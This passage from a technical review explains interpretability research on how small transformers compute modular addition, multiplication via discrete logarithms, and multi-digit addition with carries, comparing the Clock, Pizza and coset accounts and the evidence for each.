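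The transformer has two layers with one attention head each, and only the second layer has an MLP. The researchers put the "+" before the two operands and scattered blank tokens among the assignments, so the model could not rely on fixed positions. They also withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if they withheld 1+3, the model never saw c+3 with c=1 either. During training, some variables never appeared in one of the two operand positions. The trained model scored 99.4% on withheld number pairs and 99.6% on variables in unfamiliar positions.

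Exoo and colleagues traced the calculation through both layers. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it and copies that variable's name into its residual stream, while "=" reads the two operands. In the second layer, "=" attends to the numbers whose stored name matches an operand, or to the operands themselves if they are already numbers. The head adds the vectors for the two numbers and passes the sum to the MLP. In the example, the MLP should receive the same input as for 17+19.

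The measurements agree with this. The vectors entering the MLP point in almost the same direction when the same sum is written with variables or in plain numbers, but not when the sums differ. Linear probes could predict the model's output after the MLP but not before it. The researchers then extracted the circuit from the model and directly fed it the vectors for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. It answered 99.94% correctly, with about two errors. The inputs to its neurons have the form of a wave in one number plus a wave of the same frequency in the other, as in earlier work on modular addition.

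The order of learning also fits reuse. The model learned plain addition within about 5,000 steps. Its accuracy on variables jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, just as "=" began attending to the right operands. It learned to handle variables in unfamiliar positions last, around steps 14,500 to 16,000. Until then it failed when the variable b was the second operand, because "=" attended too little to b to retrieve its value. The addition circuit was already in place, and the late improvement came from better retrieval.

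The evidence for a shared module is strong in this model, but the design made sharing likely. The network has only one MLP, so a second addition circuit had almost nowhere else to form. A pretrained model has an MLP in every layer and could keep separate circuits for "17+19" and "b+19". The detailed analysis also covers only one training run, although a second run showed similar jumps at different times.

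## Whether networks learn one method or several for modular addition

The Clock algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles on a circle, and Nanda and colleagues found some version of it in every network that generalized under weight decay. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed the attention module and got a network that adds differently. Other researchers have since argued that the two methods are the same, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a method.

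Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers from scratch on addition modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. Model A gives every token the same fixed attention weight, so its heads can add the embeddings of the two numbers but cannot multiply them. Model B has ordinary attention. Both models represent the numbers as points on circles and give the correct answer for every pair.

### The Pizza algorithm

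Although Model A's heads cannot multiply, they can average the two points. Write w for 2πk/59, where k is the frequency. The midpoint between the points for a and b is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The direction on the right depends only on a+b. The factor in front of it sets the midpoint's distance from the centre and, when negative, moves the midpoint to the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. Pairs whose sums differ by 59 also share a line, because adding 59 to the sum rotates the direction by a whole number of half-turns. The 59 possible answers divide the disc into 59 pairs of opposite slices, like a pizza, and the network only has to find the pair that contains the midpoint.

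To do so, it must ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on and double the angle. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within about 0.17 of cos 2t. If x and y are the coordinates of the midpoint, then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b)).

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), though trained networks use many more. In one network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons used for a single circle.

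The last step is the same as in the Clock. At a single frequency, the two methods give each candidate answer c these logits:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is a weakness of the Pizza method when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. For such pairs the factor is cos 90° = 0, so every candidate answer gets the same logit.

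With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. At frequency 17, one of the three main frequencies in Model A, the factor for numbers 26 apart is only 0.027. The other two main frequencies, 3 and 44, give the same pairs factors of 0.53 and 0.34, so using several circles compensates for most of these near-zero factors.

Model A also has extra circles at twice its main frequencies. On these, the midpoint is cos(w(a−b)) · (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))), so the angle needs no doubling. The negated factor, −cos(w(a−b)), is close to 1 for exactly the pairs that are nearly opposite on the main circle. Zhong and colleagues saw similar circles form early in training and suspect that weight decay later makes them unimportant. Deleting them from the trained Model A lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%.

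### Testing Model A and Model B

Zhong and colleagues derived two measures from the different predictions of the two formulas. One of them, gradient symmetry, compares how a small change to the embedding of a affects a logit with how the same change to the embedding of b affects it. The effects are equal in the Pizza because the network adds the embeddings before doing anything else, but they generally differ in the Clock because it multiplies the embeddings.

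Distance irrelevance is the variation in the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same a−b, divided by the logit's variation over all pairs. When this ratio is low, the logit depends mostly on the distance between the two numbers, as expected from the Pizza algorithm's extra factor.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
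| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Model A is the Pizza and Model B the Clock, although one sentence of the paper swaps the labels.

The gradient result rules out the Clock in Model A but does not establish the Pizza, because the architecture itself makes high symmetry likely. Constant attention gives the MLP a function of the sum of the two embeddings, plus an extra copy of the second from the residual stream.

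The logits provide better evidence. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of Model A's embeddings at a time and compared all 205,379 logits with the Pizza and Clock formulas. On each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. With only one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly and failed completely at certain values of a−b. Model B's accuracy with one circle did not depend on a−b.

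These tests still examine only inputs and outputs. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric linear combination of the four input waves contains the factor cos(w(a−b)/2), so many different circuits that begin by adding the embeddings would show the same pattern. They therefore define the Pizza algorithm by its logits rather than by a particular set of neurons.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also describes networks trained with constant and ordinary attention mixed in varying proportions. At width 128, the learned method changed clearly from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. In wider networks, the change came at a higher share. The paper suggests that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. After several tries, training at width 1,024 produced a Pizza even with fully ordinary attention. Some networks may be hybrids that use one method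 on some circles and the other on the rest.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us find a number modulo 6, for example, from its remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3. The sum 4+5 is odd, so modulo 6 it belongs to {1, 3, 5}. It is also divisible by 3, so it belongs to {0, 3}. Only 3 is in both sets. Sets like these, whose members all leave the same remainder, are called cosets.

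A ReLU neuron can pick out a coset when its input is a suitable wave. Modulo 6, the wave cos(2π·2n/6) equals 1 at 0 and 3 and −0.5 at the other four numbers, so a neuron that receives it is active only on the coset {0, 3}. A prime modulus such as 7 has no cosets of this kind. The wave cos(2π·2n/7) is 1 at 0, about 0.62 at 3 and 4, and negative elsewhere, so the neuron is active on {0, 3, 4}, but at full strength only on 0. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Its members are a few steps apart when we go round the numbers in steps of a suitable size. Here the step size is 4, which takes us from 3 to 0 and then to 4.

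Approximate cosets can also have only one answer in common. The frequency-3 wave modulo 7 is positive on {0, 2, 5}, which shares only 0 with {0, 3, 4}. A network adds the logits from its frequencies, as in the Clock, rather than intersecting sets.

McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random and gives them equal weight, the correct answer scores m. They derive that it beats every wrong answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

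m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2−2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right side is 9.455/2.447, or about 3.86. Four frequencies are therefore enough, and every wrong answer scores below 3.6, while the correct one scores 4. For n = 4,999, the same settings give seven frequencies. The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the cosine's peak, so the result is best read as a rule of thumb. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so networks can work with fewer frequencies. Still, the number of frequencies in the trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

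McCracken and colleagues found evidence for a common structure in multilayer perceptrons (MLP layers without attention) and transformers with one to four layers. Most first-layer neurons, which they call simple neurons, receive a wave in a plus a wave in b at the same frequency, as in the networks of He and colleagues. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the first-layer neurons with fitted simple neurons, and later neurons with combinations of waves at the same frequencies, accuracy stayed at 100% across many training settings. In another 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, all architectures favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

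The number of frequencies a network learned depended on its architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding learned about n/2 frequencies, while adding a trained embedding or a second hidden layer reduced this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

The claim that all these networks share an algorithm depends on defining "algorithm" broadly. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every neuron with a sinusoidal input is active on an approximate coset, so finding such neurons in both the Clock and the Pizza is enough to count both as instances of the template. The template requires suitable frequencies and phases but doesn't specify whether attention, ReLU or both produce the wave in a+b, which is the step Zhong and colleagues were asking about.

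### A shared shape in the first layer

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made a more specific claim. They studied the neurons' preactivations, the values that enter the ReLU, and took all neurons of one frequency together. If a simple neuron uses the same phase φ for both numbers, its preactivation is

cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) = (cos(wa) + cos(wb))cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb))sin φ.

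Every neuron in the group then receives a mixture of the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Over all pairs (a, b), these two quantities fill a disc. If the phases for a and b are independent, the group carries four quantities, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), whose values over all pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the circle that would appear if the attention module had already computed the cosine and sine of w(a+b).

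The phases also explain the Pizza's weakness. A simple neuron with phases φ₁ and φ₂ receives

2cos((w(a+b)+φ₁+φ₂)/2) · cos((w(a−b)+φ₁−φ₂)/2).

When the phases φ₁ and φ₂ are equal, the second cosine is the same for every neuron, so it can weaken all their responses to a pair of numbers. Independent phases make this cosine vary between neurons, so no pair gets a weak response from every neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent phases, given output phases of φ₁+φ₂, answers correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

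Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They examined one frequency group from each model. In both groups, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the preactivations, and the group formed a disc. They then trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded where each neuron was most active. They compared the types by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero when the distributions are identical. The distance was only 0.02–0.03 between networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention. It was 0.17–0.21 between either of these types and perceptrons that keep the two embeddings separate, which form a torus.

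Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted the holes in the representations, since a disc has none and a circle has one. In 100 runs of each kind of transformer at each of three depths, both kinds usually had a disc in the first layer and a disc or a circle in later layers. They conclude that both kinds implement the same algorithm.

Their evidence for a shared shape is strong, and it counts against the idea that attention alone does the angle addition in a Clock network. The earlier finding by Nanda and colleagues that degree-two polynomials fit the neurons is consistent with this evidence, because they fitted the values after the ReLU, which can turn simple waves into more complicated ones.

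Two networks can start from the same disc and process it differently, so a shared shape does not prove they use the same algorithm. The study reports no interventions on the disc, so it does not establish how later steps use it. Gradient symmetry still separates networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention, with a discrepancy of 0.775, although some individual networks are hard to classify.

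Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves found one difference in the first layer. With ordinary attention, some neurons also receive a wave in a+b, which constant attention cannot produce there. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. The wave could matter for nearly opposite pairs, whose midpoints are close to the centre of the disc, even if it accounts for little of the variance. This might be why Model B stayed accurate on those pairs with a single circle. Researchers could test this by removing the wave from Model B and checking whether it then gets those pairs wrong.

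### Multiplication as addition of logarithms

The choice of waves for the analysis can also make one method look like two. Furuta and colleagues (2024) reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, while those trained on addition use only a few. Nguyen argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) that this difference comes from putting the numbers in the wrong order.

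When divided by 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which is every possible remainder except 0. The exponent that produces a remainder is called its discrete logarithm. As with ordinary logarithms, multiplying two numbers means adding their logarithms, except that the multiplication is modulo 7 and the addition is modulo 6.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
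|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm L | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| cos(2πL/6) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Multiplying 4 by 5 modulo 7 is equivalent to adding their base-3 logarithms modulo 6. Those logarithms are also 4 and 5, and their sum is 9, which is 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, and 4 × 5 = 20 is also 6 modulo 7. A network that arranges the numbers on a circle by logarithm can therefore multiply with the Clock or the Pizza.

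The bottom row of the table is a single wave, but it looks jagged because the numbers are in their usual order. When the numbers are sorted by logarithm (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5), the values are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. An ordinary Fourier transform modulo 7 does not reveal this wave, because the combined strength of the cosine and the matching sine is equal at all three frequencies. A classical result about Gauss sums shows that the same is true for every odd prime. A network with one clean wave per circle would therefore seem to use every frequency equally.

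Nguyen trained the same kind of one-layer transformer as Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out 0. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding's frequencies had a Gini coefficient of 0.07, where 0 means all are equally strong. In logarithmic order the coefficient was 0.58, and four frequencies stood out: 2, 8, 47 and 56. Of the 512 neurons, 496 had more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency in logarithmic order, compared with none in the usual order.

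The logarithms run modulo 112, which is not prime, and three of the four frequencies divide it. In McCracken and colleagues' terms, these three pick out exact cosets. Because all three are even, their waves have the same value at any two logarithms 56 apart, and only the fourth frequency, 47, distinguishes them.

Nguyen found the same pattern for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of random starts at 113. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) supports this result with a control modulo 97. Re-indexing by discrete logarithm made the structure for multiplication up to 5.9 times more concentrated, but cut the concentration for addition to 20–30% of its original value. The re-indexing therefore does not produce clean waves from every network. Nguyen's evidence describes only what the network stores. It includes no ablations and does not show whether the network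 combines the waves as a Clock or as a Pizza.

Among the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that their measure counted as circular. They set aside the others, whose embeddings seemed to form lines or more complicated curves. McCracken and colleagues repeated the analysis and found that these curves appear when the two plotted dimensions belong to different frequencies, while dimensions with the same frequency form circles.

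### What counts as the same algorithm

Modular addition and modular multiplication without 0 are both groups, meaning sets with an operation that has an identity and can be undone. Every finite group in which the order of the two inputs does not matter is equivalent to one or more modular additions done side by side. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses this fact to extend He and colleagues' account to all such groups. Researchers disagree more about universality for permutations, where order does matter.

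In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks compose permutations of five objects by representing them as matrices and multiplying the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues used the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case of whether a permutation is even or odd. The networks' neurons responded to cosets, which are sets of permutations such as all those that send 1 to 5. McCracken and colleagues cite this result to support their conjecture that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets.

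Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both explanations describe real properties of the neurons, but neither explains how the neurons work together. They proposed a third explanation that includes both properties, and tested it by writing a program that uses it to guarantee a minimum accuracy faster than running the network on every input. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. A program based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them, though Wu and colleagues caution that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit and got results in the same direction, so such results are only weak evidence for the coset explanation.

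Researchers studying modular addition agree on most of the measurements but disagree about how much detail to consider when deciding whether two computations are the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues treat multiplying two inputs and taking the absolute value of their average as different algorithms, even if both produce similar logits. McCracken and colleagues compare the two to versions of breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of points, which is the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the points in a queue or a linked list. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at the shapes of the representations and regard the disc and the torus as different ways of reaching the same final circle.

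The right level of description depends on what a researcher wants to predict. Zhong and colleagues' description can be used to predict which sums will fail when a network loses some of its circles, which the shared template is too general to do. But the template is the better guide to roughly how many frequencies a network will use for a new modulus, since the difference between Clock and Pizza doesn't predict that. The claim of universality rules out a lookup table, which would fit neither description, but it rules out much less than a claim that all networks combine their inputs in the same way.

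## Carrying digits in small transformers trained to add

The networks that learned modular addition read each number as one token. For ordinary addition, researchers usually give every digit its own token, so the network has to work with columns. Each column is still modular addition, because its answer digit is the remainder when the sum of the two digits and any incoming carry is divided by 10. The hard part is determining whether a carry comes in, since it may have started many columns to the right.

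Changing the last digit of one number by 1 can change every digit of a sum. In 445+554, each column totals 9, so no column carries and the answer is 999. In 445+555, the units total 10, so that column gives 0 and carries 1. The carry raises the tens total from 9 to 10, so that column also gives 0 and carries 1. The same happens in the hundreds, and the last carry becomes the leading digit of 1000.

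A column whose digits total 10 or more always produces a carry, one that totals 8 or less never does, and one that totals 9 passes on whatever it receives. Number the columns from 0 at the units, and let Gᵢ be 1 if column i totals at least 10 and Pᵢ be 1 if it totals exactly 9. When two three-digit numbers are added, the carry out of the hundreds is

G₂ ∨ P₂G₁ ∨ P₂P₁G₀.

When two three-digit numbers are added, a carry leaves the hundreds column in any of three cases: the hundreds digits sum to at least 10; they sum to 9 and the tens digits sum to at least 10; or the hundreds and tens digits each sum to 9 and the ones digits sum to at least 10. For 445+555, only the third case holds. A model that writes the leading digit first has to settle all three cases before it writes anything, and every extra column adds another case.

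### A one-layer model that looks back two columns

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads from scratch on five-digit sums. The model outputs a six-digit answer from left to right, and numbers are padded with zeros, so 445+555 becomes 00445+00555=001000. Training used fewer than two million of the ten billion possible questions, including extra examples of long carry chains.

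The loss for each answer digit fell along its own curve, with the units digit first. Quirke and Barez took this as a sign that the model handles the digits in separate streams. They also listed the operations that any correct method would need:

| Sub-task | What it does in one column |
|---|---|
| Base Add | adds the two digits modulo 10, ignoring carries |
| Make Carry 1 | checks whether the digits total 10 or more |
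| Make Sum 9 | checks whether the digits total exactly 9 |
| Use Carry 1 | adds a carry produced by the next column to the right |
| Use Sum 9 | passes a carry on through a column that totals 9 |

For a middle digit, such as the thousands digit, each of the three heads processes a different column. One does Base Add on the thousands, another classifies the hundreds as producing a carry, totaling 9, or neither, and the third detects whether the tens produce a carry. On sums without carries, ablating the Base Add head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, which is higher than the loss from guessing evenly among ten digits. Ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

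The MLP would then have to map 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations to answer digits. Quirke and Barez think it stores this mapping like a lookup table, but they did not test this. They also did not work out how the model finds the first two answer digits, for which it uses its heads differently.

The model computes each digit just before outputting it. Ablating the positions before "=" made no difference to the answer. Ablating the heads at a later position mostly caused errors in only the digit that the model was about to output. For example, ablating the heads at the position that produces the ten-thousands digit left 97 test answers with only that digit wrong, and the next most common error pattern occurred 7 times.

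In a one-layer transformer, a carry computed at one position can't reach any other, because the attention heads read other positions as they were before the layer ran, when each held only its own token. Quirke and Barez remark that the model could have started on the carries earlier, while it was still reading the second number, but it could not have used the results. The timing is therefore due to the architecture rather than to training.

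With three heads covering three columns, each answer digit can take account of a carry from the next column, or from the one after that if the next column totals 9. This is enough for 45+55=100, but not for 445+555:

| Column | Digit total | Carry that should arrive | Carry found by looking back two columns | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (should be 1) |
| Hundreds | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
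| Tens | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule turns 1000 into 0. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the model would do badly on such chains, and then confirmed it. A second model had the same weakness, even with different starting weights, a different optimizer and a plus sign in front of the answer.

One layer could in principle handle both ordinary carries and long chains, although Quirke and Barez assume that the model is too small to do so. The leading digit depends only on whether the whole sum reaches 100,000, and a head could pass a scaled version of that sum to the MLP by weighting each digit by its place value. The MLP would then have to distinguish 99,999 from 100,000, a difference of one part in 100,000. Looking back two columns requires much less precision and gets most sums right.

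### Two layers and a carry with three states

The follow-up, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), has changed a good deal between versions. The latest covers 46 small transformers, including a reproduction of the one-layer model. The reproduction made 12,621 errors per million questions, or 1.26%. The look-back rule fails whenever a carry has to pass through two or more columns in a row, which happens in 1.35% of random five-digit sums. The closeness of the two rates is good evidence for the rule, although it doesn't show that the model and the rule fail on the same sums.

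More heads in the single layer did not remove the errors, nor did more training examples with long chains or extra tokens between the question and the answer. The smallest design that worked had two layers with three heads each. Most of the 46 models have this shape or a slightly larger one, and each handles numbers of one fixed length, from 5 to 15 digits.

| Trained on | Models | Fewer than 10 errors per million |
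|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 16 | 13 |
| Subtraction only | 7 | 2 |
| Both | 23 | 14 |

For the models trained on both operations, the limit applies to each one separately. The 29 accurate models include addition models for every length up to 13 digits. The 14-digit model made 199 errors per million and the 15-digit model made 10.

Quirke and colleagues derived the following method from these models. The model adds the digits of each column modulo 10 and sorts each column into one of three states: a definite carry (a total of 10 or more), a possible carry (exactly 9) or no carry (8 or less). Working from right to left, it then changes each possible carry to a definite carry if the column to its right carries, and to no carry otherwise. The leading digit of the answer is 1 if the leftmost column carries and 0 if it doesn't. Every other digit is its column's sum plus any carry from the right,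 modulo 10.

For 445+555, the hundreds and tens are "possible" carries and the units are a "definite" carry. The carry from the units makes the tens carry, which makes the hundreds carry, so the leading digit is 1. The next two digits are both (9+1) modulo 10, which is 0, and the units digit is also 0.

A two-layer model can start working out carries before it reaches "=". Heads in the first layer sort columns into states while the second number is still coming in, and heads in the second layer can read the results. Some of the work is redundant. In one five-digit model, the position that writes the hundreds digit recomputes the state of the tens column and uses the earlier, fuller result only where the two differ. Quirke and colleagues think the model learned this simple check first, which is right about 90% of the time, and added the correction later.

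To find where a model performs each sub-task, the researchers treated every head or MLP at every token position as a separate node. They replaced each node's output with its average and recorded which answer digits went wrong, and on which kinds of sums. A node that sorts the tens column, for example, should attend to the two tens digits, and replacing its output should affect digits further left in sums where that carry matters. Some nodes' outputs also formed three clusters matching the three states. The one-layer model used 21 nodes, while two five-digit models with two layers used 46 and 37.

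An automated search found the same set of sub-tasks in all the accurate models, although different heads performed them in different models. Quirke and colleagues then tested four six- and eight-digit models more closely, two trained on addition and two on both operations. They swapped activations between questions and checked whether the answer digit changed as the method predicts. They also moved the carry signal gradually from "no carry" to "carry". The output of the last layer's MLPs jumped from one digit to the next, as expected if they treat the carry as a yes-or-no value.

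### What subtraction reuses

Subtraction has much the same structure. Each digit of the answer is the difference between two digits, less any borrow, modulo 10, and a borrow passes through columns with two equal digits just as a carry passes through columns that total 9. To test whether a network would use this similarity, Quirke and colleagues copied a trained addition model into a larger untrained one, then trained the result on 80% subtraction and 20% addition.

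One such model uses 96 nodes, 48 of which came from the addition model. Addition still depends on 42 of these 48, subtraction with a positive answer on 40, and subtraction with a negative answer on 29. A head that used to do only Base Add typically now also computes the difference digit for both kinds of subtraction. Heads that sorted columns for carries now also handle borrows, and the same last-layer MLPs combine digits with carries or borrows. Other heads attend to the operator and the sign of the answer, which determine which result the model uses.

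Addition and subtraction share components, but the signals passing through them are partly separate. In a six-digit model, both kinds of subtraction represent the borrow along nearly the same direction (cosine about 0.9), while addition represents the carry along a largely different one (cosine about 0.21). Patching the whole state that feeds the last-layer MLPs switched the operation, turning a subtraction answer into the correct addition digit 96% of the time, but no single direction had this effect.

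Networks that learn addition and subtraction from random weights share components in the same way, so the sharing does not depend on the copied circuit. The copied circuit has to change before it can subtract accurately. When Quirke and colleagues restored its heads and MLPs to their copied weights every 100 training steps, the model made 3,120 subtraction errors per million. This weakens the case for building large models out of verified parts. Knowing how the original addition circuit works helps, but anyone relying on the altered circuit would have to verify it again.

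### Dividing the work between layers

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) avoids the problem of writing the leading digit first. Most of its models are encoder-only, so every position can attend to every other, and three "=" tokens output the three answer digits at the same time. The task is three-digit addition with answers below 1,000, and the models trained on 30% of the 500,500 possible questions. One-layer models never became fully accurate, but two-layer models did in all six training runs.

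In the two-layer models, first-layer attention brings together the two digits of each column. The first MLP then distinguishes totals of 10 or more, totals of exactly 9, and smaller totals. Quirke and colleagues describe the same three states in a different architecture. In the second layer, one head moves information from each column to the column on its left. Kruthoff calls it the decision head because it helps decide where a carry belongs. The final MLP then adds the carried 1.

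The ablations support this division. With the final MLP's output set to zero, at least 90% of the digits in sums without carries were still correct. But when the tens produced a carry, only 14% of the hundreds digits were correct, and nearly all the rest were 1 too low. With the decision head removed, the model still added every carry it should, but in sums without carries, 48% of the hundreds digits and 69% of the tens digits were 1 too high. The model apparently needs this head to avoid adding unnecessary carries. These figures are averages over runs that varied widely.

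Kruthoff also found that removing about 86 of the 128 neurons in the final MLP stopped the model from carrying, without affecting any digit that needed no carry. These neurons make up about two-thirds of the layer, so they are hardly a small specialized group.

The division of work between layers varies. In one run with less training data, the model moved the neighbour's information in the first layer, and three-layer models seem to spread the decision over two layers. A small model that writes its answer from left to right divided the work much as the encoder-only models did. Kruthoff also found similar attention patterns in three pretrained seven-billion-parameter models.

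Three-digit sums below 1,000 are an easy test of carry chains, because a carry never passes through more than one column. The two-column rule that failed on 445+555 would solve all of them. Kruthoff's four-digit model is more informative, because its sums include carries that pass through two columns. It reached perfect accuracy, and removing its final MLP made every digit that needed a carry wrong by exactly 1.

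None of this generalized to longer numbers. Models trained on three-digit sums, in a format with room for six digits, got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right. In one model, the attention heads at first lined up the columns even at the three unfamiliar positions, and accuracy on six-digit sums was about 20% halfway through training. The pattern then decayed, and accuracy fell to 2%. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the 150,150 training examples raised six-digit accuracy to 93%. Briefly training the halfway model on 500 six-digit sums raised it to 94% and changed the overall size of the weights by only 0.2%.

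Kruthoff concludes that a few long examples let the model extend a mechanism it already has. The attention patterns and the sorting by column total support this. But the final MLP in the model with 100 added sums no longer has a clear role in carrying, and removing it mainly reduces accuracy on sums that don't carry. For models that write from left to right, 500 long examples raised accuracy only to 59% and made three-digit addition worse. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) attributes much of the difficulty with long numbers to the network's failure to track each digit's position.

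### Training a model to attend less

Researchers in these studies had to pick out the carry from many overlapping attention patterns. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead trained a model to use as few attention links as possible. Each link has a gate that is either open or closed. The query at one position and the key at the other determine the probability that the gate opens, and training penalizes the expected number of open gates.

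A December 2025 demonstration compared two transformers trained on two-digit addition, one with ordinary attention and one with sparse, gated attention. Each has four layers with one head per layer, and both give the correct sums in the published examples. In the ordinary model, attention is spread over almost all tokens. In the sparse model, each answer digit attends to the two digits of its column in the first layer, and to the carry in the second layer only if there is one.

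A link that opens only when there is a carry is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show where the model computes the carry. The gate depends on values from the first layer, so the model must already have computed something about the neighbouring column by the time the gate opens. A closed gate can also signal that there is no carry, so the missing links matter as much as the visible ones. Draye and colleagues show attention patterns for a few sums and report no ablations of this model, so the account of its method is only a plausible interpretation of those patterns.

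The experiment cannot show how the ordinary model adds, because the two models were trained separately. In the main part of the paper, Draye and colleagues give better evidence of how a sparse model relates to an ordinary one. They trained the pretrained model GPT-2 further with the sparsity penalty. On two language tasks, 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after this training. Individual attention links overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads matched at random.

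Training for sparsity keeps part of the original model's method and replaces much of the rest. Draye and colleagues accept this, saying they want a simpler computation rather than a faithful copy of the original. Their result is useful for building models that people can inspect, but it is weak evidence about models trained in the usual way. Quirke and Barez's work has a milder form of the same problem, because they chose three attention heads after finding that two or four gave attention patterns that were harder to read. With two heads, one head handled several sub-tasks, and with four, two heads seemed to split a single sub-task.

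### What "verified" means for these circuits

In an early version of their paper, Quirke and colleagues called their addition models "known-good", which required an understood algorithm, tests of every edge case, and at most one error in a million questions. They called a circuit "verified" if they had empirical evidence, which is weaker than a proof, that it contributes causally to the output in an understandable way. The latest version uses the more cautious phrase "calibrated confidence". Wu and colleagues, by contrast, wrote programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for networks that compose permutations.

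The method is correct as an algorithm. Quirke and colleagues tested a program for it on a million sums and found no errors. A short proof is also possible by checking the 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry. If the rule is right for each, it is right for numbers of any length.

Showing that a trained network follows the method on every input requires separate evidence. Kruthoff's three-digit questions are few enough to test completely, but for five digits, Quirke and colleagues had to sample. No errors in a million questions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of 3.7 per million, or about 37,000 wrong answers among the ten billion possible questions. Random samples also miss the longest carry chains. In 13-digit addition, a carry runs from the units through all the other columns about once in two trillion random sums. For five digits, researchers could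 sort the test sums by their carries and try thousands for each pattern of column states, since there are only 3⁵ = 243 patterns.

The circuit maps are less certain than the accuracy figures. For most of the 29 accurate models, the maps are based on the automated search and ablation. The published map of one five-digit model has a first-layer head at "=" combining carry results that the same layer computed at earlier positions, which is impossible because a head cannot read its own layer's output. Either the second layer combines those results or the first-layer head works directly from the digits.

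Quirke and colleagues found another gap in their map themselves. When they ablated every node outside it, addition still worked, but a model trained on both addition and subtraction got some subtraction digits wrong. The map had missed several heads in the last layer that together deliver the borrow. Swapping the whole group's activations always changed the answer digit, but swapping any one head's did almost nothing, so ablating nodes one at a time had made each look unimportant. Restoring about ten nodes brought subtraction back to at least 94% accuracy, whereas restoring randomly chosen nodes had little effect until about 80 were restored.

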